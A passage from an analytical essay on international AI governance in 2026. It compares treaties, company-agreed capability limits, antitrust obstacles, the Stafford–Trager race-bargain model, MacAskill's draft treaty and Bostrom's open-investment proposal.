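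China has founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. On 16 July, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed the agreement to establish it, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). It aims to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". These aims would not require a joint laboratory or limit anyone's training runs.

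China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping called in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control. Beijing risks little by taking these positions while Washington blocks a treaty. They do not show whether China would let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

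The European Union already regulates AI at home, but its leaders are spending mainly to catch up. Ursula von der Leyen said in Dublin on 13 November that Europe needs at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026).

Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" of common principles on 30 November and plans to pursue it when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI must serve the public and stay out of the hands of "bad actors". Britain's AI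 Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so this is one of the few plans that would bring them into the same talks.

On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so his successor will have to persuade governments to develop the framework.

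The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, shows how much a group of willing states and companies can agree on. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The signatories could start sharing alerts immediately, but the text doesn't require any of them to slow down.

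None of these initiatives would merge existing frontier developers. For now, a laboratory that depended on American and Chinese membership would have no government sponsor in either country.

### Companies and the antitrust problem

Some companies are more willing than their governments to accept limits. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI went to the United Nations in September to ask for oversight. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, according to *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The same article says several top executives signed an agreement with Trump in September that focuses mainly on self-regulation.

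Altman and Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI, made a more specific proposal on 30 November, as The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Developers would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and each developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing the next limit.

OpenAI suggests measuring a model's ability by its perplexity, which reflects how well it predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity.

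Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He offered to collaborate and published Anthropic's figures, but objected that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Developers could use reinforcement learning to make a model more capable without changing how well it predicts text. An international laboratory could help by developing better tests, even if it never trained a frontier model.

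Limits that companies agree on may also be illegal. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

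The subscribers will have to prove that an agreement existed, and executives can hold similar opinions without making one. American law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation. A real agreement to delay better products would be much harder to defend. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding among engineers protected public safety. Courts might treat a private agreement to slow AI the same way.

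A joint laboratory has some legal advantages over a bare agreement to slow down. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against its harm to competition. Companies that register the venture also face lower damages if they lose an antitrust suit. But the act generally does not protect agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture. So the exclusivity clause, which would do the most to slow the race, would also expose companies to the greatest legal risk.

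Governments could remove this risk by imposing the limits themselves. Congress could pass a law that implements the charter and explicitly exempts companies that follow it. The Defense Production Act, which officials raised in the dispute with Anthropic, is a narrower option. It lets the government approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims.

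In November, most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for sharing test results and incident reports, but it would be a weak basis for a merger or a shared halt because private plaintiffs could still sue.

Even with legal protection, companies would need a reason to join. MacAskill proposes contracting AI development out to one or more of them, which would be very lucrative for those chosen but could ruin the others. The charter could reduce the others' resistance by giving every company that stops frontier training some equity in the laboratory.

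### Technology in exchange for restraint

The nuclear non-proliferation treaty of 1968 offers a precedent for compensating those who agree to stay behind. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return the treaty guaranteed them access to civilian nuclear technology. In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) use a mathematical model to examine when a similar bargain could stop an AI race.

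The model has a leader and a laggard. In each round, both decide whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both. After an unknown number of discoveries, one player reaches "transformative AI", which gives it a lasting advantage and does lasting harm to the other.

Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either breaks the bargain, the race resumes. The laggard gets technology without paying for research, and the leader knows it will finish first. Accidents are also fewer because only one player is experimenting.

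In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, the bargain works only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If the gap is one, the laggard thinks it has a good chance of winning and keeps racing. If the gap is three or more, the leader feels safe enough to keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect".

In this example, the laggard keeps racing however far behind it is, because ordinary discoveries are valuable to it even if it loses the race. Each one is worth about 8.5 to the laggard over time and costs it about 3 in research and accidents. If ordinary discoveries were worth much less, a distant laggard would stop racing even without an agreement.

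Higher stakes can make the bargain easier to reach. In the same example, the loser of the race loses 4 in every later round. When Stafford and Trager reduce this loss to 1, no gap between the leader and the laggard allows an agreement, because the leader has too little to fear from a race. Describing defeat in frightening terms might therefore make the leader more willing to share, but it also gives a close laggard a stronger reason to race.

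A charter could improve on this by making defeat less harmful only for the state that is behind. If China trusted an American promise never to use advanced AI against it, China would have less reason to race. American leaders would fear a Chinese victory as much as before, so they would still have a reason to share. But it would be hard to make such a promise believable.

Stafford and Trager find that paying the laggard to stop can fail where sharing technology works. Suppose a laggard five discoveries behind would have no hope of catching up, so the leader could stop paying it. The laggard foresees this and resumes the race at a gap of four, while it still has a chance. The leader foresees that too and stops paying at three. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, so the agreement fails from the start. Sharing technology avoids the problem because it keeps the laggard close enough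 to resume the race if the leader cheats.

The players can reach a bargain without perfect knowledge of each other. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, and in another the leader can hide its discoveries. Bargains are still possible in both versions under some conditions, such as when transformative AI is probably many rounds away. This is encouraging for negotiators who cannot get intrusive inspections, but less relevant if the decisive breakthrough is close.

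The model has only two players, and nobody can measure the gap between the United States and China in "discoveries". Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. With a gap that size, both sides might cooperate, or Beijing might still expect to win. The bargain would also require the laggard to let the leader reach transformative AI first, which China may never accept.

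### What a state in good standing would receive

To be in good standing under MacAskill's draft treaty, a non-member state would have to keep verifiably to the training limit and not have attacked members, including by cyberattack. In return, it would get a share of the profits, paid access to some of the laboratory's models and the right to trade in products made with AI. Members would promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty, and to give others a fair share of newly valuable resources. A state that lost its good standing would be cut off from all AI-related trade.

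The 10 per cent of equity for these states is less generous than it sounds. Half goes to countries in equal shares and half in proportion to population. If the laboratory paid out $1 trillion in profits in a year, and all of the roughly 185 countries outside the founding group qualified, each country would receive about $270 million, plus about $7 per inhabitant. Barbados would get about $960 per person and Kenya about $11. China would get about $10 billion, or 0.05 per cent of its annual output. The offer would be attractive to small states, but China would be very unlikely to give up its frontier models for it.

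The laboratory can cut off profits and paid access when it no longer fears competition, the same weakness that Stafford and Trager found in cash payments. Under the draft treaty, members decide by a two-thirds vote whether a non-member is in good standing. An independent panel would judge this more fairly, and placing some of the laboratory's data centres in non-member states would give outsiders leverage if members broke their promises.

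Many outsiders want to build AI as well as buy it. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). MacAskill's draft, by contrast, lists the ability to buy frontier chips as a benefit for members only.

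A regional pool could be useful without threatening the agreement. A pool of 1,000 H100s could support universities and public services but would need about 80 years to perform 10^27 operations, the draft treaty's threshold. If training methods became six times more efficient each year, though, then after three years the pool could train a model in about four months that would be as capable as one trained with 10^27 operations today. The operators would therefore have to monitor large jobs and update their limits.

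Countries that cannot train a frontier model can still refuse to host a foreign company's secret data centre, help trace smuggled chips and report cyberattacks. A charter that rewarded this help would get more from them than one that only rewarded them for not training models they could not train anyway.

### When sharing arms the recipient

Nuclear history gives reasons for both hope and caution. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Stafford and Trager cite research suggesting that countries given civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue weapons. One of those studies also finds that countries that sign the non-proliferation treaty are less likely to start a weapons programme. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Most major suppliers then made their help conditional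 on non-proliferation agreements.

These findings do not prove that the treaty caused the restraint, because countries that did not want weapons were probably more willing to sign. They do suggest that help is safer when it comes with conditions and inspections. It also matters what the leader shares:

| What outsiders receive | Can the giver take it back? | Help in building a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
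| Safety tests and incident reports | No | Usually little |
| Use of a model on the laboratory's servers | Yes | Some, through distillation |
| Time on a shared chip pool | Yes | Little if the pool is small and monitored |
| A share of the profits | Only future payments | Some, if spent on chips |
| Model weights | No | A great deal |
| The latest training methods | No | A great deal |

The leader prefers to offer benefits it can withdraw, while the recipient has more reason to trust benefits it can keep. Safety tests and incident reports suit both, so they are a sensible place to start, but a country that could build its own frontier models would probably need something more valuable. The laboratory could share training methods that are a year or two old with such a country, as in Stafford and Trager's bargain, and stop sharing them if inspectors found a secret project.

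### Limits first or ownership first

Some safety advocates consider a laboratory a distraction. They would start with a treaty that sets red lines (things no developer may do) and then create an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They believe a catastrophe could be only months or years away, and that the world lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. If both premises are right, governments should not spend years negotiating who owns a laboratory. Guterres's suggestion to start with safety measures and testing is close to this view.

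Supporters of an international project doubt that powerful states will accept limits without compensation. They reason that nobody can force a great power to comply, so the agreement has to be worth keeping. MacAskill wants non-members to benefit too, so that they have less reason to steal models, race or threaten war. The history of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty supports their view. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to the first American-Soviet draft, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty only after the superpowers had added the promises on civilian nuclear technology.

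It is unclear from past agreements whether benefits or limits should come first. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes nuclear energy, opened 11 years before the non-proliferation treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 began with limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but China and India joined only after richer countries agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help poorer ones replace those chemicals.

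Montreal suggests a way to combine the two approaches. A few governments could agree on red lines and inspections now, and offer access to safety research, cloud computing and a regional chip pool to any country that complied. This would not require a new frontier laboratory. The offer might win over Kenya or Brazil, but it would do little to persuade the United States or China, which already have better AI than the pool could provide. They would need another motive, such as fear of an accident or of each other.

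The choice therefore depends partly on how soon dangerous AI may arrive. If it may arrive within two years, even an imperfect limit among a few developers is more useful than a laboratory that opens in five. If it is further away, governments have time to build an institution that makes restraint worthwhile for longer.

### Shares instead of a laboratory

If a treaty is out of reach, another option is to leave AI development to companies but let people and governments worldwide buy shares in them, as Bostrom (2025) proposes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. The host government would regulate safety and promise not to seize the companies. There could be several companies or one favoured "AGI Corp", which might buy up its competitors with the government's help.

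Bostrom expects shared ownership to reduce hostility. A rival state with shares in the leading company would profit from the company's success and have some influence over it. Members of the rival's elite might also own shares and so have something to lose from sabotage. In the race model, which Bostrom helped to write, this would lower enmity without changing the gap. If enmity fell from 0.5 to 0.4 in the worked example, the risk of disaster would fall from 60 to 50 per cent.

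He also argues that open investment would be fairer than a national project, which would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who live outside the United States. Poor people would still have little influence, though governments and charities could buy shares on their behalf. Open investment does well in this comparison because a national project is so exclusive, but an international laboratory that gave every country some equity might do better for people who cannot afford shares.

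This approach is faster in practice because stock markets and company law already exist. Bostrom described Anthropic as a private company in 2025, but its shares had begun trading by 19 November 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Foreign investors can therefore buy a stake in a leading developer without waiting for a treaty.

Owning shares does not guarantee influence. Bostrom shows how a company might separate profit from control by using three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If 90 per cent of the shares had one vote, 9 per cent had ten and 1 per cent had a thousand, the one-vote shares would receive 90 per cent of the profits but carry less than 8 per cent of the votes, and only the holders of the 1,000-vote shares could slow the company down.

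Rivals may also doubt that the host country would respect their property in a crisis. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Bostrom suggests placing data centres in several countries, so that other governments could seize them if the United States broke its promises. But the United States can already block foreign investments on security grounds, and it would probably not let China buy 20 per cent of AGI Corp, which Bostrom gives as a possible upper limit for one country.

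Bostrom accepts that share ownership is not currently enough to make America's rivals abandon their own projects, though it might make those projects less urgent. If the evidence of danger became overwhelming, share ownership might also be enough to persuade them to rely on the shared company. Open investment would not slow the companies, and easier access to capital could even speed them up. Governments would still need to limit dangerous training, but they could do so through regulation or a later treaty without first agreeing on who should own the laboratory.
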